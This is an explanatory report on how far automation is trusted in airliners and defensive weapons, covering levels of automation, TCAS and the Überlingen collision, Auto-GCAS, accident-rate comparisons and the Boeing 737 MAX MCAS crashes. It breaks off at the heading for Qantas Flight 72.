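# Automation in air travel and defensive weapons: the safety risks and how much automation to accept

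## What is automated in aircraft and defensive weapons

Automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do, following rules people set in advance. Commercial aircraft and defensive weapons both depend on it heavily. On a typical airline flight, computers hold the course, height and speed for most of the time between take-off and landing. In this report, defensive weapons, or self-defence systems, are weapons that protect a ship, vehicle, base or city against incoming attack. For decades, navies and armies have had some that can detect an incoming missile, aim at it and fire without waiting for an order.

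Aircraft and defensive weapons both sometimes kill people by mistake. A single error may kill one person or several hundred, but the harm stops there, and investigators can usually work out what went wrong. How much control over these machines should people give to automatic systems when the worst plausible accident is grave but bounded?

That bound makes this a non-existential risk, meaning that the harm, however grave, would not cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The loss of a full airliner is a catastrophe for everyone affected, but regulators can count such losses, compare them with the deaths that the same automation prevents, and change the rules.

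### From sensor to action

Automation in airliners and defensive weapons follows the same steps of sensing, classifying, deciding and acting. "Deciding" here means only that the computer selects an action by applying calculations and rules that engineers wrote beforehand.

As an airliner in cruise nears its destination, probes on the fuselage measure air pressure, from which computers derive airspeed and altitude. Small vanes measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air, gyroscopes and accelerometers track its attitude and motion, and radio and satellite receivers supply its position. The computers then do some fairly simple classification, comparing readings from duplicate sensors and determining whether the aircraft is on its planned path and within its safe speed range.

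Three devices then calculate what the aircraft should do. The flight management computer stores the route the crew entered before departure and calculates where the descent should begin and how fast the aircraft should fly at each point. The autopilot calculates the pitch and bank needed to stay on that path, and the autothrottle calculates the engine thrust needed to hold the speed. In a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A320, flight control computers turn both the autopilot's commands and the pilot's own inputs into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In a Boeing 737, an older design, the autopilot works through mechanical linkages. The sensors register the result, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Many fly-by-wire aircraft also have envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within its safe range of speed, angle and load even when the pilot's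 input would take it outside that range.

Pilots still choose the autopilot's mode, enter the altitudes that air traffic control assigns, steer around storms, and set the flaps and landing gear by hand.

In a defensive weapon, the chain begins with radar, which sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. A computer joins successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, speed and heading. Classification matters far more here than in an airliner, because the system has to distinguish missiles from aircraft, and hostile aircraft from friendly or civilian ones. It uses speed, height and course, along with IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. For the firing decision, the computer predicts where each object is going and when it will arrive, ranks the threats and assigns a weapon to each. Either an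 operator or the computer then gives the command to fire. The interceptor, which may be a guided missile or a stream of shells, destroys the target by hitting it or exploding close to it.

In the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO's Allied Command Transformation, the defence analyst Paul Scharre gives a more detailed list of functions that already contain some automation. It includes acquiring, tracking and identifying targets, aiming, setting priorities among targets, timing the shot, homing and detonation. A fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft beyond visual range relies on automation to find and identify it and to guide the missile after launch, but the pilot decides whether to shoot. This is the usual pattern in modern weapons. Defensive systems are the main exception, because there can be too little time for a person to decide on each shot.

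### The main defensive weapons

A missile skimming the sea comes over a ship's horizon very roughly 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it covers that distance in about 80 seconds. A supersonic missile may take less than 30. If several missiles arrive together, the crew has to divide that time among them.

Ships defend themselves in layers. Aegis, the American naval combat system, links a powerful radar, computers and missile launchers, and can defend a group of ships as well as the one that carries it. Its crew can make each firing decision themselves or let the system fire at any tracked object that meets criteria they have approved beforehand. The last layer is Phalanx, a rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun with its own radars on the same mount. It can search for targets, track them, fire and check the result by itself at ranges of a kilometre or two.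 Armies use a land version of the gun against rockets and mortar shells.

On land, the American Patriot missile system defends an area against aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Israel's Iron Dome intercepts shorter-range rockets and shells. Its computer predicts where each one will land, and the battery fires only at those heading for places worth defending, which saves interceptors. Vehicle protection systems such as Israel's Trophy have the least time to react. They use small radars to detect a rocket or anti-tank missile and launch projectiles to break it up just before it strikes. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in under a second, so the crew has no time to approve the launch.

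Scharre reported that at least 30 nations had deployed or were developing such weapons by the mid-2010s. He also noted that militaries had used them only for the immediate defence of bases and vehicles with people in them. The operators are on the same base or vehicle as the weapon, so they can physically override it if the software fails or someone hacks it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's control over an automated machine. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), United States policy uses the same distinctions and classes a "fire and forget" missile as in the loop because a person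 picks the target, even though the missile then guides itself there.

Patriot's category depends on the mode it is in. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe two modes in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches unless the operator vetoes it within about 15 seconds. They add that crews typically left Patriot in automatic mode.

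The phrase "on the loop" therefore covers very different situations. Fifteen seconds is enough time to press a button, though perhaps not to find out whether the computer is right. The crew of a tank with a protection system doesn't have time to stop an individual shot. They can only turn the system off before they drive past friendly infantry, or after it has fired at the wrong thing. Scharre counts vehicle protection among the human-supervised systems, which fairly describes the crew's authority but overstates what they can do in the moment.

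Pilots are mostly on the loop. The autopilot flies while the crew monitors, and either pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a thumb button. Cummings and her co-authors call this kind of work "human supervisory control", in which a person intermittently gives a computer commands and receives feedback while the computer runs the process. The term applies equally well to an airline captain in cruise and a Patriot operator.

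### Levels and functions of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a finer scale, called levels of automation, before most of these arguments were made. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, they studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, where an operator on the surface has to leave some of the work to a computer at the other end. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed the levels to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

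The scale has ten levels. In the version that later writers usually reprint, the person does everything unaided at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without involving the person at all. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at level 5 and its automatic mode is at level 6, so moving the person from "in" to "on" the loop raises the automation by one level.

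A difference of one level of automation can change an operator's work. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. The level 2 display gave operators detailed information and did some light filtering, while the level 3 display used a search algorithm to narrow the choices and showed the result graphically. In preliminary trials, military personnel generally agreed that the level 2 display overloaded them, but they also felt that the level 3 display left out too much for them to understand the problem fully.

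Critics complained that the scale did not help designers choose a level, but Sheridan later pointed out that the original paper was never meant to do that. A harder problem is that a single number cannot describe a whole machine. An airliner on autopilot might rate about 7 for holding its altitude and 1 for lowering its landing gear, and an average of the two would be meaningless.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with this by splitting a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. These correspond closely to sense, classify, decide and act. Designers can set a different level of automation for each function. The table applies this to three of the systems above, with rough ratings of "high" and "low" instead of numbers.

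| Function | Airliner descending on autopilot | Patriot in semi-automatic mode | Vehicle protection system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: sensors feed the computers continuously | High: radar builds the tracks | High |
| Analysing it | High for position and speed, lower for weather, which the crew judges | High: the computer classifies the tracks and the operator can question the result | High |
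| Selecting a decision | Mixed: the computer plans the descent, the crew accepts or changes it | Lower: the computer proposes, the operator approves | High |
| Implementing the action | High for thrust and control surfaces, manual for flaps and landing gear | High: the missile launches and homes automatically | High |

The Patriot column shows why requiring an operator's approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The operator decides whether to fire, but the computer does the sensing and classifying, and the operator relies mostly on the label it gives the track. If that label is wrong, a person who is fully "in the loop" may approve the wrong shot.

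Even a division into four functions may be too coarse. Cummings and her co-authors cite later work that divides each function into sub-tasks with their own levels of automation. They also discuss adaptive automation, in which the level rises when the operator is busy and falls when the workload drops. American weapons policy takes a similar approach. It calls for "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, and the Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper saying that what is appropriate can vary between the functions of one weapon.

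These scales don't measure how sophisticated the machine is. Scharre observes that a land mine and a toaster both run on very simple mechanical switches, and both work without a human in the loop once someone has set them. The land mine is more dangerous only because of its task. A more sophisticated computer also doesn't necessarily have more authority, since an elaborate system may only give advice while a simple one fires a weapon.

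### How the two sectors differ

The manufacturer, airline, pilots and passengers all want the same outcome from an airliner's automation, and nobody gets hurt when it works as its designers intended. A weapon's automation is built to destroy things, and correct operation can look identical to a terrible mistake from the launcher because the only difference is the identity of the target.

This complicates even the word "accident". UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, covers autonomous weapons in general and defines an accident as a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or causes harm at a time or place nobody intended. The definition fits a false engagement, in which a weapon fires at something it should not have attacked. It fits the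 opposite error less well, because when a weapon holds its fire and an enemy missile gets through, the enemy's missile does the killing. Designers have to weigh both errors, since requiring more certainty before firing lowers the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft but raises the chance of losing the ship. An autopilot with contradictory sensor readings can often disconnect and return control to the pilots, which is frequently, though not always, safe. A defensive weapon under attack has no comparably safe option, because people can also die if it does nothing.

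An opponent will study a defensive weapon to find ways to defeat it, so the weapon's sensors have to cope with deliberate deception. UNIDIR lists jamming (drowning a signal in noise), spoofing (feeding the system a false one) and decoys among the causes of failure. Airliners that pass near war zones also pick up jamming and false satellite-navigation signals, but they are seldom the intended targets.

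An opponent also creates a trade-off that airlines do not have to consider, because measures that make a weapon safer for its own side and for bystanders could make it easier to beat. Pilots want automation that does the same thing every time, so that they can anticipate it. UNIDIR doubts that a commander would want a friendly autonomous weapon to be too predictable, because an adversary who can anticipate it can counter it. The same commander might prefer radio silence, to preserve surprise, over a link that would let an operator watch the weapon and shut it down.

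## How automatic warnings and recoveries prevent crashes

The benefit of automation is hard to measure because it consists largely of accidents that never happen. Three systems show it more clearly than most because each has one narrow job and acts only when a crash is close. Ground-proximity warning systems alert the pilots and leave the response to them. The collision-avoidance system TCAS gives pilots a specific instruction. Auto-GCAS, used on American fighters, takes over the controls.

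### Ground-proximity warning

In many of the worst accidents of the early jet age, the crew of a working aircraft mistook their position or height in cloud or darkness and flew into a hillside. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain.

The warning equipment that airlines began to install in the 1970s relied on a radio altimeter, which measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground below. A computer calculated how fast that height was shrinking and sounded an alarm if the rate was dangerous. Because the altimeter pointed straight down, the crew got very little warning of a steep slope ahead.

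The modern terrain awareness and warning system adds a stored map of terrain heights. The computer takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, projects the flight path forward and compares it with the map. If the path passes too close to the ground, the crew typically hear a caution about a minute before the predicted impact and a command to pull up about half a minute before it. They then disconnect the autopilot, apply full power and climb. Because landing also brings an aircraft close to the ground, the map includes runways, and the computer relaxes its limits as the aircraft approaches one. An error in the satellite position or the map can cause a false alarm or prevent a warning about a real hill, which is one reason the system still uses the radio altimeter.

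According to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026), the share of jet flights with both terrain warning and a flight management computer rose from 68% to 99% over 20 years, while the rate of fatal terrain collisions fell by 94%. The share of flights lacking one or both systems fell from 32% to 1%, a drop of 97%. The two declines would be about this close if nearly all of these crashes happened to aircraft lacking this equipment. This doesn't prove that the equipment prevented the crashes, because the aircraft without it were also older and probably flew more often for airlines with less money for training.

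### How TCAS works

TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, needs no help from the ground. About once a second it sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the devices that answer radar with an identity and an altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and successive replies show how fast the gap is closing. A guide from Turkey's airports authority, DHMI, explains the calculation that follows:

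time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners 12 nautical miles apart would meet in 48 seconds if they were closing at 900 knots, but in six minutes if one were overtaking the other at 120 knots. Time is therefore a better trigger for a warning than distance. TCAS also applies a minimum distance, because two aircraft converging very slowly could otherwise get dangerously close without setting off an alert.

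The crew first get a traffic advisory to help them look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If the danger continues, a resolution advisory follows about 10 to 15 seconds later, with a spoken instruction such as "climb" or "descend". To choose the direction, TCAS calculates how far apart the aircraft would pass in each case. Slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) give the target as 300 to 700 feet of vertical distance. If only one direction achieves that, TCAS selects it. If both do, it selects the one that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

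TCAS detects nearby aircraft, classifies the threat they pose and selects a manoeuvre, which in most aircraft the pilot then flies by hand. The scheme depends on the pilots of both aircraft following the instructions on their displays.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were approaching each other over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. Two pilots were flying the Boeing from Bergamo to Brussels, and the Tupolev was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. He didn't notice the conflict in time.

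*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders. Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the controller began telling the Tupolev to descend quickly, a message that took almost eight seconds. Just as the Tupolev's crew started down, 36 seconds before the collision, the two planes' TCAS units told the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

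The Boeing's captain followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot at the controls hesitated and pulled back slightly. The controller then repeated his order to descend and added that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The Tupolev's descent steepened. Eight seconds before impact, TCAS issued an instruction to climb faster, and the copilot again pointed this out. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

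The Boeing's crew had reported their TCAS descent to Zurich, but only 23 seconds after the instruction, with 13 seconds left.

The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against TCAS as the immediate causes. It also blamed the rules, which it found incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal reported that Russian procedure at the time gave priority to the controller's instruction, while European procedure gave priority to TCAS. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller had priority.

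MiGFlug also cites the BFU's finding that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The collision happened because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If both had followed the controller, the aircraft would probably still have missed each other. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time their paths crossed, so it would have passed well below a Boeing that stayed level.

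### Why the machine's instruction prevails

A very similar event had already happened over Japan on 31 January 2001. A Boeing 747 was descending on a controller's clearance when TCAS instructed its crew to climb, but they kept descending. The crew of a DC-10 obeyed their own TCAS instruction to descend. FlightGlobal put the closest distance between the aircraft at about 10 metres. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and avoided a collision, but their violent manoeuvres injured people on board.

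The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, responded to the two cases together. In a letter to governments (ICAO, 2002), it pointed out that its 1997 training guidance had already told pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict. The operating rules now had to state this plainly. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gave two reasons for following TCAS. A controller may not know that TCAS has issued an instruction and may contradict it. The two aircraft's TCAS units also coordinate their instructions, so a pilot who does the opposite may fly into the path of an aircraft whose crew are complying.

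Under the amended procedures, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the advisory is over. ICAO also warns pilots against trusting their eyes over the instrument, particularly at night, because the aircraft they can see may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

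Aviation authorities had, in effect, given a computer system, TCAS, precedence over controllers trained to keep aircraft apart. The task is narrow, and the computer has clear advantages in it. It measures the distance between the aircraft more often than the controller's radar does, sends its instructions directly to the cockpit, and can assign one aircraft to climb and the other to descend without a conversation. Pilots may still refuse an instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, windshear or the ground take priority over TCAS.

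On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, TCAS would rate a 4, because it recommends an action and a person carries it out. The ICAO rule removed most of the pilot's choice without changing TCAS. An automated system's authority therefore depends on the procedures around it as well as its design.

A rule that crews must follow TCAS does not guarantee that they will. In June 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally near Bern after one crew first followed TCAS, then returned to the controller's instructions. This account comes from a forum post by Squawk7777 (2013) that copies a summary of the Swiss investigation, so the details may be inaccurate. A report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation traced many of the operational problems with TCAS to misunderstandings of how it works.

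Engineers have also changed the software. According to an FAA introduction, version 7.1 is better at reversing its instructions in a "vertical chase", in which both aircraft climb or both descend, as happened at Überlingen. It also replaces the instruction "adjust vertical speed" with the clearer "level off".

TCAS suppresses its climb and descend instructions below roughly 1,000 feet, where a sudden manoeuvre could itself cause a crash. In January 2025, a regional jet on final approach to Washington's Reagan National airport collided with an army helicopter below that height, killing 67 people. FlightGlobal attributes the accident to airspace design that let helicopter routes run beside or across the approach paths, despite years of near-miss reports.

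### Auto-GCAS

Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. Pilots can also become disoriented or fixate on a target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force estimates that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of deaths in the F-16 and 26% of aircraft losses.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, combines satellite positioning with a digital terrain map, much as an airliner's terrain warning does. It continually checks whether the terrain around the aircraft's projected path leaves enough room to recover. The defence journalist Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the system prompts the pilot when it detects an imminent impact. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control, steers the aircraft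 clear and hands control back. In an F-16, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot can override the recovery.

Auto-GCAS intervenes late by design, because fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. A system that interrupted them early would spoil attacks, and pilots would soon switch it off. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed Auto-GCAS with Lockheed Martin, says the recovery starts "at the last instant".

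AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto-GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. This is the highest official figure, but the page is undated and the count may be out of date. Defence Blog reported an earlier count of 10 pilots and nine F-16s. AFRL, one of the system's developers, also estimates that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 collisions with the ground, but this is harder to check than the individual saves.

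Each save also rests on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Some pilots might have recovered unaided, but in at least one case that seems very unlikely. A foreign pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a manoeuvre, and Auto-GCAS rolled his F-16 upright and recovered it. According to Air Force Reserve Command, he later visited the test squadron that had proved the system. Major Aaron George, a pilot from that squadron, had died with a photographer in 2001 when their jet, which had no Auto-GCAS, flew into the ground.

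Auto-GCAS has more authority than TCAS, but only for a few seconds and for one purpose. This makes it easier to accept than a system that flies the whole mission. Some light aircraft can now even land themselves if the pilot collapses.

### What airline accident rates show

The crashes that TCAS and terrain warnings prevent are harder to count, because an airliner that avoids a mountain usually completes its flight normally. The alternative is to compare accident rates. Airbus sorts Western-built jets into four generations by technology and calculates a ten-year average accident rate for each.

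| Generation | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Roughly one fatal accident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (ten years to about 1981) | 400,000 flights |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 (ten years to about 2008) | 900,000 flights |
| 3, from 1980 | Screens, flight management computers, terrain warning | 0.14 (2016–2025) | 7 million flights |
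| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 (2016–2025) | 25 million flights |

The fall from 2.45 to 0.04 is about 98%, but not all of it is due to automation. The figure for generation 1 describes flying in the 1970s. Since then, engines have become more reliable, simulators have improved training, radar covers more of the world, and airports have better runways and landing aids. Crews have also learned to challenge a captain's mistakes. Airbus attributes part of the fall to regulation, training and safety culture.

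Comparing generations 3 and 4 is fairer because both rates cover the same decade, but newer aircraft may fly more often for richer airlines and into better airports. Generation 4 jets have made only about 293 million flights in total, so a rate of 0.04 per million over the last ten years can represent no more than about a dozen accidents. With so few accidents, a few decisions about classification can affect the rate. Airbus puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, along with its two crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which automation pushed the nose down. It also leaves out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, a generation 4 aircraft, until investigators establish the cause. Airbus has a commercial interest in the result because its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025.

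Comparing accidents by type gives better evidence than comparing totals. Envelope protection should mainly prevent loss of control in flight, and Airbus found that the rate of fatal accidents of that kind was 91% lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3. For runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, the rate was 60% lower. If better airlines or airports were the only cause, there would be no obvious reason for the largest improvement to be in the type of accident that envelope protection targets. Envelope protection therefore probably saves lives, though these figures don't show how many.

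FlightGlobal counted 11 fatal airline accidents worldwide in 2025, which killed 420 people. The average for 2016 to 2025 was 13 accidents and about 280 deaths a year. More than half of the 2025 deaths came from the Air India crash, which killed 260 people, including 19 on the ground. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths in 38.7 million flights, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). Airbus counted only three fatal accidents because it excludes propeller aircraft and the Air India crash. It uses ten-year averages because a single accident can account for most of a year's deaths.

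### Glass cockpits in light aircraft

Small private aircraft offer a test of whether modern cockpit technology makes flying safer by itself. Within a few years their manufacturers replaced dials with computer screens, an arrangement pilots call a glass cockpit. By 2006 more than 90% of new piston-engined aircraft had one. Investigators could compare these aircraft with otherwise similar ones that were still flying with dials.

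The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, compared light aircraft with glass cockpits to those with conventional instruments in *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010). It examined accidents from 2002 to 2008 among single-engine aircraft of the same makes and models, built between 2002 and 2006. Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?* reports 125 accidents among 5,516 aircraft with glass cockpits and 141 among 2,848 with conventional instruments, or about 2.3 and 5.0 accidents per hundred aircraft, respectively.

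The fatal accident rate, by contrast, was higher for aircraft with glass cockpits. In 2006 and 2007, the years for which the NTSB had estimates of hours flown, these aircraft had 1.03 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with 0.43 for aircraft with conventional instruments.

The screens may not have caused the difference. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the FAA, explained that flying schools used more of the conventional aircraft than of the glass-cockpit ones. Students make many short flights and have many accidents at take-off and landing, usually at survivable speeds. Owners of glass-cockpit aircraft made longer trips and flew more in cloud, where accidents kill more often. But they also had more experience and better qualifications, which should have lowered their risk. The NTSB concluded that glass cockpits had not significantly improved safety, which is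 a weaker claim than that they made flying more dangerous.

Manufacturers objected that the study didn't compare aircraft on similar missions or establish whether the instruments had played any part in the accidents, Aviation Safety reported. Plane & Pilot also criticised the low response to the survey used to estimate hours flown. In *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*, the flight instructor and blogger Trescott compared both groups with the whole American light-aircraft fleet, which had 1.18 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2007. The glass-cockpit rate was close to that figure, and the conventional group's was unusually low, which fits the NTSB's explanation about flying schools. Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says* reported that a later study of some 20,000 aircraft by a pilots' association also found no reduction in accident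 rates, and more accidents at take-off and landing in the newer aircraft.

A glass cockpit mostly presents information that the pilot has to understand. In April 2007 a pilot near Luna, New Mexico, had a blocked pitot tube, the probe that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. With conventional dials he would have lost only his airspeed reading. Instead he lost airspeed, altitude and rate of climb, and saw only a message that the air data computer had failed. Airline pilots must qualify on each type of large jet they command, and practise such failures in a simulator. The FAA required no equivalent training for this pilot's display, and its written tests did not yet include questions about glass cockpits.

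## How a bad signal or faulty software moves an aircraft

When the pilot near Luna lost his airspeed and altitude readings, his controls still worked because only he moved them. On an airliner, the same readings also go to computers that can move the tail, so a false one can push the nose down before the pilots know anything is wrong. False readings led to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people and injured more than 100 people on an Airbus A330 in 2008. In 2025, a sudden pitch-down injured 22 people on an Airbus A320, and investigators have not yet fully explained it.

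### From the sensor to the tail

An airliner's horizontal tail raises and lowers the nose in two ways. The elevators, hinged flaps along its rear edge, act quickly. The stabiliser, the large surface in front of them, tilts slowly to keep the aircraft in balance, so the pilots don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the controls. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, the elevators can't overcome it.

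The most important reading here is the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, which vanes measure. Above a certain angle, the airflow breaks away from the wing and the aircraft stalls. On an Airbus A330, an air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) converts a vane's position into a number, adds a label identifying the quantity, marks it as valid or invalid, and sends it to the flight control computers. The computers check the number, apply their rules and send a command to the actuators, the hydraulic jacks that move the elevators.

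An error can enter at any of these steps. A bird can break the vane, ice can jam it, the ADIRU can attach the wrong label, or a fault in a computer's memory can change the command. Simple checks catch some of these errors by rejecting numbers that are impossible or that change faster than an aircraft's motion could cause. They don't catch a wrong number that looks reasonable, so engineers install several sensors and computers and compare their outputs.

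### How redundant channels vote

If two sensors disagree, a computer can detect that one is wrong but not which one. With three, it can use the middle value. If three vanes read 2.1, 2.3 and 50 degrees, the middle value is 2.3 and the bad reading has no effect, whereas the average would be about 18.

Computers can vote on their results in the same way. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes triple modular redundancy, in which three channels perform the same calculation and a voter picks the answer that at least two of them share. Each flight control computer on the A320 instead has two halves, one that issues commands and one that checks them. If the halves disagree, that computer drops out and another takes over.

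The benefit of redundant channels depends on their failing independently. Suppose each of three channels has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance that at least two fail in the same hour is then about 3 in 100 million. Now suppose 1% of failures come from a cause that makes all three fail at once. This adds a 1 in a million chance of losing all three, which is more than 30 times the chance of two or more independent failures. Installing a fourth identical channel would barely reduce it.

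A software error is the clearest example of a shared cause of failure. Three computers running the same faulty program will produce the same wrong answer, and the voter will pass it on. Manufacturers therefore sometimes use different processors and have separate teams write the programs, as Airbus did for the A320's two main types of flight control computer. This does not protect against a mistake in a specification that both teams use.

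Voting also fails when most of the sensors are wrong in the same way. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar positions as it climbed out of Bilbao, so the computers rejected the third, which was working. As the climb continued, the computers treated the false readings as an approaching stall and lowered the nose, and the captain could not raise it fully even with his stick fully back. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled it. They later switched off part of the air data system, which removed the stall protection and restored normal handling.

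### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward. At high angles of attack the engine housings produced extra lift, so the pilot needed less force to pull back the control column, when certification rules require more. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

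Boeing's first version of MCAS needed two signals, a high angle of attack and a high load on the aircraft, and could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. When Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the load condition. MCAS then depended on a single angle-of-attack vane on each flight, although the aircraft had one on each side.

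Each MCAS activation lasted up to about nine seconds. A pilot could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but MCAS started again if the vane still gave a high reading five seconds after the pilot released the switches. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total, so the stabiliser moved further nose-down with each activation if the pilot's corrections were too small.

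Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left vane reading about 21 degrees too high. The Indonesian investigators, KNKT, concluded in their final report (2019) that an American repair shop had probably miscalibrated the vane, and that mechanics had installed it the day before without a properly recorded test. The false reading set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the control column, and the crew also received warnings that their airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. When they raised the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

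Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the previous evening. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they took several minutes to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, then adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight. The FAA responded to the crash by ordering airlines to remind pilots of this procedure, but the order left MCAS unchanged.

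On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, but the stabiliser had already moved well nose-down. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail prevented the pilots from turning the trim wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the vane. The NTSB and France's BEA also objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew handled the aircraft. Neither disagreement changes the problem with the design, because a bird or an electrical fault can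 disable a single vane.

Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and at that level the rules allowed it to rely on a single sensor. In choosing that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, correct it with the column and trim switches, and cut power to the trim motor if necessary. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated a failed vane, which would also have set off the stick shaker and other warnings.

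Investigators for the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Boeing had also made the problem harder to recognise. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but Boeing disabled that cut-out while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when the pilot was pulling. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing left any explanation of MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

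Regulators grounded the fleet within days of the second crash. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020 with new software that compares the readings from both vanes and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling the column. The FAA also required simulator training. These changes remove most of the need for pilots to respond quickly and correctly, which was the weakest part of the original safety case.

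### Qantas Flight 72

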